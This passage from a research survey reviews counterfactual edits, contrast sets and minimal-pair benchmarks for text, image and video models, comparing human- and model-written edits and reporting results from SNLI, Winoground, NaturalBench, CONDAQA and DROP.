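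| Polyjuice | Crowdworkers | 40–63% of edits had kept their label |
| CORE | The target given to GPT-3 | 40–41% of labels were wrong |
| DISCO | A separate classifier | Crowdworkers agreed with 83.1% |
| Human revisions of SNLI | The editor, then other workers | Crowdworkers agreed with 82.6% |

### When the judge shares the writer's errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 edits and 200 of them have the wrong label. A judge that accepts 90% of the good edits and 10% of the bad ones keeps 720 good and 20 bad, so 2.7% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the judge makes many of the same mistakes as the writer and accepts half of the bad edits, it keeps 100 of them, and 12.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. Adding a second judge that makes the same mistakes raises this share to 13.4%, because it accepts the same 100 bad edits and rejects another tenth of the good ones.

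Language models do seem to share errors in this way. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) gave several models edits with wrong labels and found that the models strongly tended to agree with whatever label they were shown. GPT-4 did this less, but it strongly preferred its own edits.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) combines several of these methods in one pipeline. It first finds the two-word phrases in SNLI's hypotheses that best predict a label, such as "nobody is" and "is sleeping". GPT-5 mini then edits the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label. Both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must approve the edit.

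Both judges follow instructions to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. Under that rule, "The woman has a dog" contradicts every premise that doesn't mention a dog, though many readers would call the pair neutral. Two judges that follow the same rule will agree on such cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct. Román Jaimes also checked the test pairs by hand but reports neither an error rate nor the share of edits that the judges rejected.

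Training on the edits raised the consistency of the ELECTRA-Small classifier from 63.5% to 81.0% on 468 pairs. When the model was trained only on the edits and their originals, its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, redrawn for each pass through the data, kept accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain in consistency.

The test pairs come from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so the gain doesn't show that the classifier would handle edits from other sources better. The pipeline's edits are also never meant to produce a neutral label, and only a sixth of the examples in the training and test pairs are neutral, compared with a third in SNLI. A classifier could score higher on this test partly by answering "neutral" less often.

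### Comparing machine and human editors

Nguyen and colleagues compared edits by people and by several language models for sentiment, inference and hate speech tasks. The models wrote fluently but changed more of the text than necessary. They were better at reversing sentiment than at changing the label of an inference pair or a hateful post. Training on human edits gave much better results than training on the models' edits.

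A useful training set for hate speech detection needs edits in both directions, but chat models are trained to refuse to turn a harmless post into a hateful one. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that safety training also explains why GPT-4 prefers its own edits, which contain no harmful content. Researchers remain interested in automating these edits, and *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) lists 2023 work by Sen and colleagues that applies generated edits to harmful-language detection.

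The quality of a model's edits also depends on how well it does the task itself. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), language models did well on most tasks but struggled with relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things in a text are related, for example that one founded the other. An edit for this task has to change the relation while keeping the two names and their types consistent. Instruction tuning seemed to help.

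These comparisons cover models up to GPT-4. The models of 2026 are far better at inference and probably make fewer labelling errors, but Román Jaimes's pipeline, which used newer models, has no reported error rate that would confirm this.

### Results on tests written by people

Training on 80,000 edited questions raised LXMERT's accuracy on Bitton and colleagues' edited test questions from 67.2% to 77.2%, and MAC's from 51.5% to 68.4%. Both models scored slightly lower than before on the original questions. The training and test edits came from the same templates, so the models may have learned little beyond those templates.

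DISCO allows a better comparison because Chen and colleagues tested the same RoBERTa models on pairs edited by people and on pairs edited by GPT-3. People labelled all of the test pairs. The scores measure contrast consistency.

| Added to 100,000 SNLI pairs | Human edits of SNLI | GPT-3 edits of hard SNLI pairs | GPT-3 edits of WANLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| Human revisions and originals (8,330 examples) | 63.6 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
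| DISCO data (about 65,000 examples) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |

DISCO's data raised the score by 5.0 points on human edits and by 8.4 to 9.2 points on edits by GPT-3, so much of the gain, but not all, carried over to tests written by people. On human edits, DISCO's data were only half a point better than Kaushik's human revisions, despite having nearly eight times as many examples. Kaushik's revisions had an advantage on that test because the same pool of workers wrote both the revisions and the test.

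Training with DISCO's data also beat training on ordinary examples alone, which the human revisions of 2019 had failed to do on inference. RoBERTa scored 78.5% and 78.2% on the two hard parts of MNLI after training on all 549,000 SNLI pairs. With 100,000 SNLI pairs and DISCO's data, it scored 80.5% and 80.2%. This is better evidence for training on inference edits than the small experiments of 2020 provided. But the changed labels may not explain the whole gain, because GPT-3 also supplied new wording and a larger classifier chose which examples to keep. The comparison also leaves out cost. DISCO sends a separate request to GPT-3 for every phrase in a premise and discards many of the answers, and Chen and colleagues say the expense kept them from testing each part of the method.

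On film reviews, human revisions still give better results on human-written edits. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, in Dixit's experiments.

| Added to the IMDb reviews | Experts' contrast sets | Crowdworkers' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| CORE edits | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| Human revisions | 86.7 | 88.5 |

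The same workers wrote both the human revisions used for training and those in the last column, so shared writing habits may explain the lead there. Those habits can't fully explain the lead on the experts' contrast sets, which other people wrote. Accurate labels and smaller changes probably also helped. Howard and colleagues report a similar split, in which their loose edits did better on most out-of-distribution reviews while human revisions did better on human-written edits.

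The 2026 experiments on multilingual edits and distillation, described earlier, also showed mixed or small gains on test data that the generator did not produce.

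## Minimal pairs for models that see and read

A model that answers questions about photographs can score well without using the photographs, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. Editing the question may only replace one clue with another. Asking the same question about two similar photographs with different answers is safer, because a model that uses only the question will get at least one wrong.

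### One question, two photographs

The first version of the VQA (visual question answering) dataset had 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they mostly asked about things that were in them.

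*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already balanced yes/no questions about clipart by pairing each scene with a closely related one that reversed the answer. Photographs were much harder to change at the time, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. Crowdworkers saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions. Ten other workers then answered the question for each new photograph, and in about 9% of cases their most common answer was the same as for the original. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, contains about 1.1 million pairs of questions and photographs.

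The table compares MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge, with a network given only the questions. The last column is the difference between their results.

| Training data / test data | Questions only | MCB | Gain from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original / original | 48.2 | 60.4 | 12.2 |
| Original / balanced | 41.4 | 54.2 | 12.8 |
| Balanced, same size / balanced | 41.5 | 56.1 | 14.6 |
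| All balanced data / balanced | 43.0 | 59.1 | 16.1 |

MCB lost 6 points on the balanced test, and the network without photographs lost 7. MCB therefore benefited as much from the photographs as before, and its score fell because the answers were harder to guess from the questions alone. Training on an equally large set of balanced pairs increased the benefit from the photographs by only about 2 points, although the training and test pairs came from the same procedure.

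### Winoground: the same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) varies the text as well as the image. Each of its 400 examples has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The task is to match each caption to its photograph. A model that only considers which words occur can't tell the captions apart. Four experts wrote the examples, borrowing the idea from Winograd schemas.

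The models in this test give every caption C and image I a match score, s(C, I). If C₀ belongs with I₀ and C₁ with I₁, a model passes an example under these conditions:

- **Text score** (the right caption for each image): s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)
- **Image score** (the right image for each caption): s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)
- **Group score**: all four inequalities hold

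Like contrast consistency, the group score gives no credit for a partly correct example.

If the match scores are random, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities in the text score compare four different numbers, so they are independent, and both hold with probability ½ × ½ = 25%. The same is true of the image score. The four inequalities in the group score share numbers, so we can't just multiply their probabilities. Together they require both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are highest, and only one meets this requirement, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%.

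Thrush and colleagues tested a dozen kinds of model. Four of them are in the table, along with people.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

No model reached the chance level on the image or group score, which is again a sign of repeated choices. A model that scores the same photograph higher for both captions always fails the image score. Most models had a group score of 0% on examples whose two photographs looked very similar because they came from the same series.

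The human scores probably understate how well people can do the task. At least ten crowdworkers judged each caption with one image at a time, and the match score was the share who said the two matched. "The kid looks at them with the magnifying glass" fits a picture of a child looking through the glass better than one of a child holding it, but all ten workers accepted a similar caption for both pictures. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do better if they saw the whole example.

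### What else makes Winoground hard

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, examined what the Winoground examples require besides attention to word order. In 38 of them, the answer depends on something small, blurred or hidden in the background. In 56, at least one image is unusual, and in 50 a caption is awkward or hard to parse. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), the same analysis found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning. One of these requires reading the French word "chaud" in a picture and knowing it means "hot".

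CLIP's group score was 0% on the 38 visually difficult examples, which may reflect trouble with the images more than trouble with the language. But the models also did poorly on the 171 examples that had none of the listed complications.

Diwan and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell the two captions apart. They generated paraphrases of each caption and examined the models' internal representations of them. In LXMERT, a flat boundary separated the two captions' paraphrases 81.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% when the paraphrases were assigned to two groups at random. But using the paraphrases to match captions to images raised LXMERT's group score only from 2.8% to 3.3%. Diwan and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is connecting the text to the image. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion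 about CLIP.

### Captions that give themselves away

With only 400 examples, Winoground can't measure particular skills precisely. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a test with more than 50,000 cases. Each case has one image, a correct caption and one or more wrong ones. Some wrong captions swap two objects, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". Others swap properties or shuffle the words. CLIP chose the correct caption in 63% of the object swaps and 62% of the property swaps, where guessing would score 50%.

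They propose an explanation based on how CLIP learns. During training, CLIP receives a batch of images and captions and is rewarded for matching each image to its caption. The other captions usually describe something else, so knowing which words occur is nearly always enough. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, most models still found the right image almost as often.

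ARO itself had a shortcut, because its wrong captions could be implausible (grass eating a horse) or ungrammatical (shuffled words). Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two programs that never see the image, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. Choosing the higher-rated caption beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks.

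SugarCrepe, their replacement, removes these clues in three steps:

1. ChatGPT writes the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. For "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older method produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman".
2. People remove any new caption that still fits the image, as can happen when "child" becomes "girl".
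3. A program calculates how far the correct caption is ahead of the wrong one in plausibility and in grammar. It then discards pairs until, for every combination of leads, there are equally many pairs in which the wrong caption is ahead by the same amounts.

Both programs scored between 49% and 50% on the 7,512 remaining pairs. This follows from the third step, which used the same two programs, so other clues might still help a different text model. No such clues can help on Winoground, because each caption is correct for one of the images. A model that doesn't use the images ranks the same caption higher both times, so its text score is zero.

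CLIP models reached up to 97% accuracy on SugarCrepe when the wrong caption named a different object. When the wrong caption swapped two objects, the best model reached 67%, compared with 99% for people.

### Training on hard negatives

A hard negative is a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with hard negatives made by swapping words, and they added similar-looking images to each batch. NegCLIP scored 81% on ARO's object swaps, up from CLIP's 63%, and chose the correctly ordered caption over four shuffled ones 86% of the time, up from 46%. It remained about as good as CLIP at ordinary image classification and retrieval.

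Hsieh and colleagues repeated the training with different kinds of hard negative and tested the models on both old-style captions and SugarCrepe. All the fine-tuned models in the table learned from the same image collection, COCO.

| Hard negatives in training | Swaps: old style / SugarCrepe | Replacements: old style / SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 / 70.8 | 77.1 / 84.8 |
| Swapped words | 94.5 / 76.2 | 82.9 / 85.5 |
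| Replaced words | 90.0 / 74.9 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| (People) | 100 / 99.5 | 95.3 / 98.7 |

Training on swapped words raised accuracy on swaps by 26 points with the old captions but by only 5 points on SugarCrepe, so most of the original gain seems to come from learning to spot odd captions. The remaining gain is real but small, and because SugarCrepe's images also come from COCO, the table doesn't show how well that gain carries over to other pictures.

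Gains were most uneven for negation. Training on captions with an added "no" or "not" brought accuracy on old-style negated captions to 99.5% but barely changed SugarCrepe scores. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP and related models still confuse "a dog on the grass" with "a dog not on the grass". Some models fine-tuned on synthetic negated captions returned images unrelated to the text.

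Changing the image as well should make it harder for a model to rely on odd captions. The experts who edited NLVR2 in 2020 replaced whole photographs, but image generators can now repaint a single object. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest a change, such as "dog" to "doll", and an image generator to repaint that part of the photograph. For changes in number or position, it generated the original image too. A model that answers questions about images then checked the results and rejected 75% of them.

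An example entered the test set only if at least four of five crowdworkers approved it at each of four further steps. Only 26% of the images passed the first step, mostly because the others looked unnatural. The final test has 2,084 examples, each with a single change to an object, a property, a number or a position. The models Awal and colleagues tested handled objects and properties fairly well but scored below chance on positions.

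The 64,392 training examples did not go through the human checks, so many of their images probably look unnatural. Fine-tuning on them still improved CLIP and a larger model, Idefics2, on most of ten benchmarks from other sources. CLIP also got better at ordinary retrieval on COCO. These results are broader evidence of transfer than NegCLIP's, though some of the ten benchmarks also test small changes in captions or images.

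Researchers have also started to train models on pairs of videos. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes a method that keeps both videos of a matched pair in the same training update, much as Qiu and colleagues put a text and its revision in the same batch.

### Two images and two questions

Chat models answer questions instead of giving match scores, so newer tests replace Winoground's captions with questions. Each group in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two real photographs and two questions, and swapping only the photograph or only the question changes the right answer. A model passes a group if it gets all four answers right. Random guessing passes 6.3% of groups, a lower rate than on Winoground because the four answers can be independent.

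The builders looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, had matched wrongly. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, and two people had to agree on every answer. The set has 7,600 English examples. Many of the 55 models tested use a version of CLIP to process images, so choosing photographs that CLIP mismatched may have put those models at a disadvantage.

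GPT-3.5, which was given no images, stayed at chance even after fine-tuning on half of the data. GPT-4o passed 39.6% of the groups, OpenAI's later o3 passed 55.1%, and people passed 92.1%. Weaker models often gave the same answer for both photographs. For example, the smaller BLIP-2 model was right 56.2% of the time when each answer was scored separately, but it was right for both photographs on only 14.0% of questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

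Video adds another shortcut, since a single frame often reveals the answer. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of short videos that show the same people, objects and background and differ only in what happens over time. In one example, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. The two questions are whether she speeds up and whether she slows down. People filmed 58% of the videos, and the rest came from the internet or simulations.

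Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on TimeBlind, passing 48.2% of its 600 groups. GPT-5 passed 46.3%, and people passed 98.2%. Both models were better at recognising an event than at judging how fast or how forcefully it happened. They saw one frame per second, which could hide a quick movement, but Li and colleagues found that extra frames or more reasoning helped little.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a larger set called Minimal Video Pairs, with 55,000 questions about physical events. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the same question correctly for both videos. The best model scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing.

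### Matching the whole group at once

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. Each Winoground group can be matched in only two ways, so they add up the match scores for each and accept whichever total is higher. A model passes if

s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀).

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Image I₀ | Image I₁ |
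|---|---|---|
| Caption C₀ | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Caption C₁ | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The model scores C₁ higher than C₀ for both images, so it fails the text score and the group score. But the margin is larger with I₁, where C₁ is the correct caption, so the correct pairings total 0.59 and the incorrect ones 0.56. Comparing these totals cancels any general tendency to score one caption or one image higher, and leaves the model's information about which caption goes with which image.

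Under this rule, CLIP's score on Winoground rises from 7.3% to 60.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 69.8% to 91.4%. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune each model on the matches it chose, so that it passes under the original group score on the same examples. They describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above the human score of 85.5%.

The new rule helps the model a lot because it assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image and uses all four scores together. A model with random scores would rise from 16.7% to 50%. After correcting for chance, as in the earlier section on scoring, CLIP scores 20% and GPT-4.1 scores 83%. With 400 examples, CLIP's uncorrected 60% is about four standard errors above guessing, so CLIP does have some information that the group score didn't show.

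The comparison with people is unfair, because their 85.5% comes from the stricter group score. Anyone who passes an example under that score also passes under the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% under the matching rule and probably more. Fine-tuning on the chosen matches uses no gold labels, but it uses the test examples and knowledge of how they are grouped. That grouping isn't available when someone asks a model about a single photograph.

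NaturalBench reports a similar adjustment and acknowledges that it departs from the task of answering one question about one image. Each model's threshold was shifted until the model gave each of the two possible answers twice across the four questions in a group. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, while the chance level rose only from 6.3% to 16.7%, so the better odds of guessing correctly explain little of the increase. GPT-4o often had the relevant information but was too biased towards one answer.

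Zhu and colleagues' full method fine-tunes a model repeatedly, starting with its most confident matches and moving to less confident ones. It also helped on tests with a single image, where the gains can't come from an easier scoring rule because the matching rule and the group score are the same. On WhatsUp, a single-image test of spatial relations, accuracy rose by up to 85.7% of its starting value. However, the model still adapts to the test examples.

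### Where models still trail people

The table gives the best published results without the matching rule or fine-tuning on the test.

| Test | Best model | Model score | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 85.5 | 16.7 |
| NaturalBench | o3 | 55.1 | 92.1 | 6.3 |
| Minimal Video Pairs | Best of 2025 | 40.2 | 92.9 | 25.0 |
| TimeBlind | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 98.2 | 6.3 |

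All of these models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may have narrowed the gaps. Chat models are also harder to test on Winoground, because the usual way of getting match scores requires access to their output probabilities, which GPT-5 didn't provide when Zhu and colleagues ran their tests in September 2025. On ColorSwap, where each example also has two images and two captions, GPT-4.1 already had a group score of 91.1%.

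Part of the gap between models and people on NaturalBench arises because a group counts as passed only if all four answers are right. On single questions, o3 answered 86.1% correctly and people answered 97.5%. If o3's mistakes were unrelated, it would pass 0.861⁴ = 55% of groups, which is almost exactly its actual score. On TimeBlind the gap is large even for single questions, of which Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.2% correctly and people answered 99.3%. Events that unfold over time therefore remained much harder for these models than still photographs.

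## How large language models do on contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned models. Prompted models have had less chance to learn a dataset's artifacts, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, known as HELM, tested whether they handle edits better. It gave 30 models up to five worked examples per task and included the contrast sets for IMDb and BoolQ, keeping only the edits that change the gold label. A model's score on each example is its lowest score on any version of that example, much as in contrast consistency.

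The most accurate model on IMDb was GLM-130B, an open model from 2022 with 130 billion parameters. When prompted, it scored 95.6% on the original reviews and 86.9% when it also had to get the edited versions right. Automatic changes that keep the label, such as misspellings, lowered its score by only 1.7 points. BERT's reported consistency on these reviews, the share of pairs in which it got both versions right, was 77.8% in 2020. For people, that share must have been at least 88.2%, so GLM-130B's score was already close to the lowest that people could have had.

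Smaller models did far worse. OpenAI's babbage, with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 52% to 8.6% on IMDb, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, fell from 55% to 3.6% on BoolQ. HELM suggests that a model that doesn't react to such edits is probably relying on irrelevant features of the text. But these two models may simply have given nearly every example the same answer.

### Which models the later papers test

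*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) tested two 13-billion-parameter chat models, Tülu 2 and Llama 2, and found a large gap between task performance and contrast consistency across tasks. On BoolQ and ROPES, Tülu 2 was less consistent than FLAN-T5, an older instruction-tuned model, although the two differed little in ordinary performance. FLAN-T5's instruction tuning included BoolQ, which may have helped it on that task.

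*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests that checks models against the European Union's AI Act, includes the same IMDb and BoolQ edits but scores them by plain accuracy, which may not show when a model ignores the edits.

Some papers whose titles mention large language models test much smaller ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) tests ELECTRA-small, a fine-tuned classifier, and reports a drop in accuracy from 89.9% to 72.5% on SNLI. The edits replace words with synonyms and are meant to keep the label, so the drop is a sign of oversensitivity. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) uses large language models to write the contrast sets, but it also tests fine-tuned classifiers.

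### Negation

CONDAQA, the reading test about negation, is one of the few contrast sets with results for both old and recent models. Each question comes with four versions of a passage: the original, a paraphrase, a scope edit that changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit that removes the negation. In one original, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. The scope edit leaves only the car, which changes the answer to a question about whether he could play his guitar afterwards. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), the set has 1,289 original passages and over 200 ways of expressing negation, including prefixes such as "un-" and phrases such as "instead of".

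The scores below come from two papers that measure accuracy on different data, so they are not strictly comparable across papers. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports accuracy on all questions in the test set. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports accuracy on only the original passages in the development set.

| Model | Accuracy measured on | Accuracy | All four versions right |
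|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | All questions | 54.1 | 12.7 |
| RoBERTa, extra negation training, fine-tuned | All questions | 68.0 | 33.4 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, 2022), prompted | All questions | 54.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | All questions | 58.9 | 14.8 |
| o3-mini, prompted | Originals | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | Originals | 78.8 | 48.5 |
| People | Originals | 91.9 | 81.6 |

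The extra training in the second row taught RoBERTa to predict, from one sentence, whether the next would contain a negation. It worked best with words such as "uncomfortable", where the negation is part of the word. The same training raised Llama 3.2 3B's consistency by only half a point.

Larger prompted models are about three times as consistent as those of 2022, but still more than 30 points behind people. Part of that gap arises because a model must answer all four questions in a group correctly to pass it. If Llama 3.3 had the same 78.8% accuracy on every version and its mistakes were unrelated, it would pass 0.788⁴ = 39% of groups. It passed 48.5%, so its mistakes tend to fall in the same groups. By the same calculation, o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, would pass 27%, but it passed 45.9%. Neither result suggests that the model generally ignores edits.

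Scoring the original with one edit at a time gives a clearer picture:

| Both versions right | Paraphrase | Scope edit | Affirmative edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.6 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| o3-mini | 69.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 |

A model that repeats its right answer after an edit passes the paraphrase pair but fails whenever the edit changes the label. People score 7 points lower on scope edits, which change what the negation covers, than on paraphrases, and both models score 14 points lower. The models' errors on this test therefore come partly from ordinary misreading, which already shows in the paraphrases, and partly from difficulty with changes in scope.

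*ScoNe* (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) contains sets of six inference examples. Each example has up to two negations, and none, one or both of them affect the label. RoBERTa and DeBERTa solved the test after fine-tuning on many examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT models failed with most prompts, including those asking for step-by-step reasoning, but InstructGPT succeeded at completing short stories that contained the same kind of problem. The failure therefore came more from the unfamiliar format of inference questions than from negation itself. Small models can similarly follow a grammatical rule and still fail when asked about it.

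Small prompted models also fail differently from fine-tuned ones. NMoNLI, another test in Tan and Blanco's paper, consists of negated inference pairs. For example, "The man doesn't own a dog" entails "The man doesn't own a poodle", but "The man owns a dog" doesn't settle whether he owns a poodle. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 6% each, as you would expect from models that ignore "not" and so give the opposite label. Llama 3.2 scored 43.5% with 1 billion parameters and 48.5% with 3 billion, which is close to guessing between the two possible labels and shows no consistent rule.

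### Numbers, and edits that a model wrote

DROP, a test of counting and arithmetic over paragraphs, also remained hard for models in 2025. On the original questions, Gill and colleagues report an F1 of 84.3 for o3-mini and 70.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 96.4 for people. Consistency was 53.5% for o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama. They give no human consistency score for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from harder questions or doubtful labels.

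They also had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions and edits for passages from both datasets. One of the researchers discarded invalid examples, and crowdworkers supplied the answers. The next table compares results on the generated DROP examples with results on a sample of the human-written edits. Both sets of edits add a reasoning step to the question.

| Both questions right | Human-written | Machine-written |
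|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 60 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22 | 44 |

Every model did better on the machine-written pairs, though Llama 3.3 only slightly. On CONDAQA, however, Llama 3.3's consistency fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, taking it from best to worst of the five models, while GPT-4o's rose from 37.2% to 47.7%. Gill and colleagues conclude that machine-written sets are unreliable even for ranking models. They may be right, but the CONDAQA percentages imply only about 43 groups, so the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way.

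Sixteen researchers in language processing compared machine-written examples with human-written ones, and more often than not judged that the machine-written ones followed the instructions at least as well. A contrast set can therefore pass a quality check and still be too easy.

### Public answers, wrong labels and prompts

The 2020 contrast sets are on the public web, so later models may have trained on them, which could raise or lower their scores. A model that has memorised both the original example and the edited version scores too high. But the original probably has many more copies online, and a model that has memorised only the original may repeat the old answer after the edit and score too low.

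The best control for memorisation is to write new edits that no model can have seen and compare the scores. Gill's machine-written sets come close, since they put new questions to old passages. If memorised answers had raised the models' scores on the public versions, the models should have scored lower on the new ones. They mostly scored higher, which gives no sign of inflation, but the new questions could have been easier and hidden the effect. A convincing test would need people to write new edits following the original instructions.

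Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If a random 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 97% on single examples, 94% on pairs and 89% on groups of four. In Gardner and colleagues' own check, people agreed with the gold label on 93.9% of the edited IMDb reviews and 90.3% of the edited PERSPECTRUM claims. When a model scores above those levels, someone has to examine the disagreements to tell whether the model or the label is wrong.

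Gill's raters accepted only 61.3% of CONDAQA's human-written scope edits and 64.5% of its paraphrases as valid. These low rates overstate how many labels are wrong, because the raters judged whether each edit followed the instructions for its type, and an edit that changes too much can still have the right answer. The human consistency of 81.6% is better evidence that most of the labels are correct.

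Changing the prompt can affect a model's score more than the edits do. In HELM, a model from Anthropic scored 67.3% on a question-answering test with one prompt format, but the same format cut BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, Anthropic's model and OPT-175B scored within 3 points of each other when the models rated each answer separately, with a correction for how likely the answer was on its own. When the prompt listed all the answers, their scores were almost 40 points apart.

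*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how often models give the same answer when a question is paraphrased. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more stable (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and some of the least accurate were the most stable. A model that favors one answer regardless of the question would be both stable and inaccurate.

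A fair comparison uses the same prompt for the original and edited examples, repeats the test with several prompts and reports the spread of scores. It also includes edits that don't change the label, as CONDAQA does.

### Where the gap has closed

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents a contrast set for detecting misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Its minimal edits change whether a sentence uses a slur, merely mentions it or objects to it. Simple classifiers scored between 68% and 93% on single sentences and at most 82% on pairs. A strong prompted language model matched the gold label on all 416 items. The labels follow from a small number of sentence frames, so they are probably easier to predict than the labels of real posts.

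The gap has also closed for some mathematics problems, where o1-mini did as well on edits that changed only the answer as on the originals. It was nearly closed on film reviews by 2022, but it was still wide on CONDAQA and DROP in 2025, including for o3-mini. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. The BoolQ figures for prompted models date from 2022 and 2023.

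None of them covers medicine or law either. The 2026 study of medical triage described earlier used rewrites that left the right verdict unchanged, so it can show that a model reacts to irrelevant wording, but not whether the model changes its decision when one altered symptom means it should.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

A contrast set compares a model's decision boundary with the correct one. Several researchers have instead tested whether a model can locate its own boundary. The model answers a question, edits the input so that its answer would change, and then answers the edited version in a new conversation, without access to its earlier responses. The edit works if the answer changes as intended. This test doesn't measure whether either answer is correct, because a model with a wrong rule can follow that rule both when it writes the edit and when it answers the edited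 version.

Larger models are much better at making small edits that change their own verdict. Kalyvas and colleagues found that, when simply asked for a minimal edit, Llama's 1-billion-parameter model succeeded on 3% of film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model on 82%. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded on 94% of both reviews and inference pairs. On average, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

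They also tried asking the model to list the words behind its verdict and then edit only those. They conclude that this step makes the edits less faithful, meaning less likely to change the answer. Their tables support that only in comparison with a third method, in which the model could see its first answer while writing the edit. Averaged over all models and both tasks, edits changed the answer 63% of the time with the list of words and 62% with the plain request.

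*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on a wider range of tasks. The table shows how often the four larger models' edits worked. In the income task, the model reads a description of a person and predicts whether they earn over $50,000. The mathematics task uses school-level word problems from GSM8K, and the edit had to produce a particular new answer.

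| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
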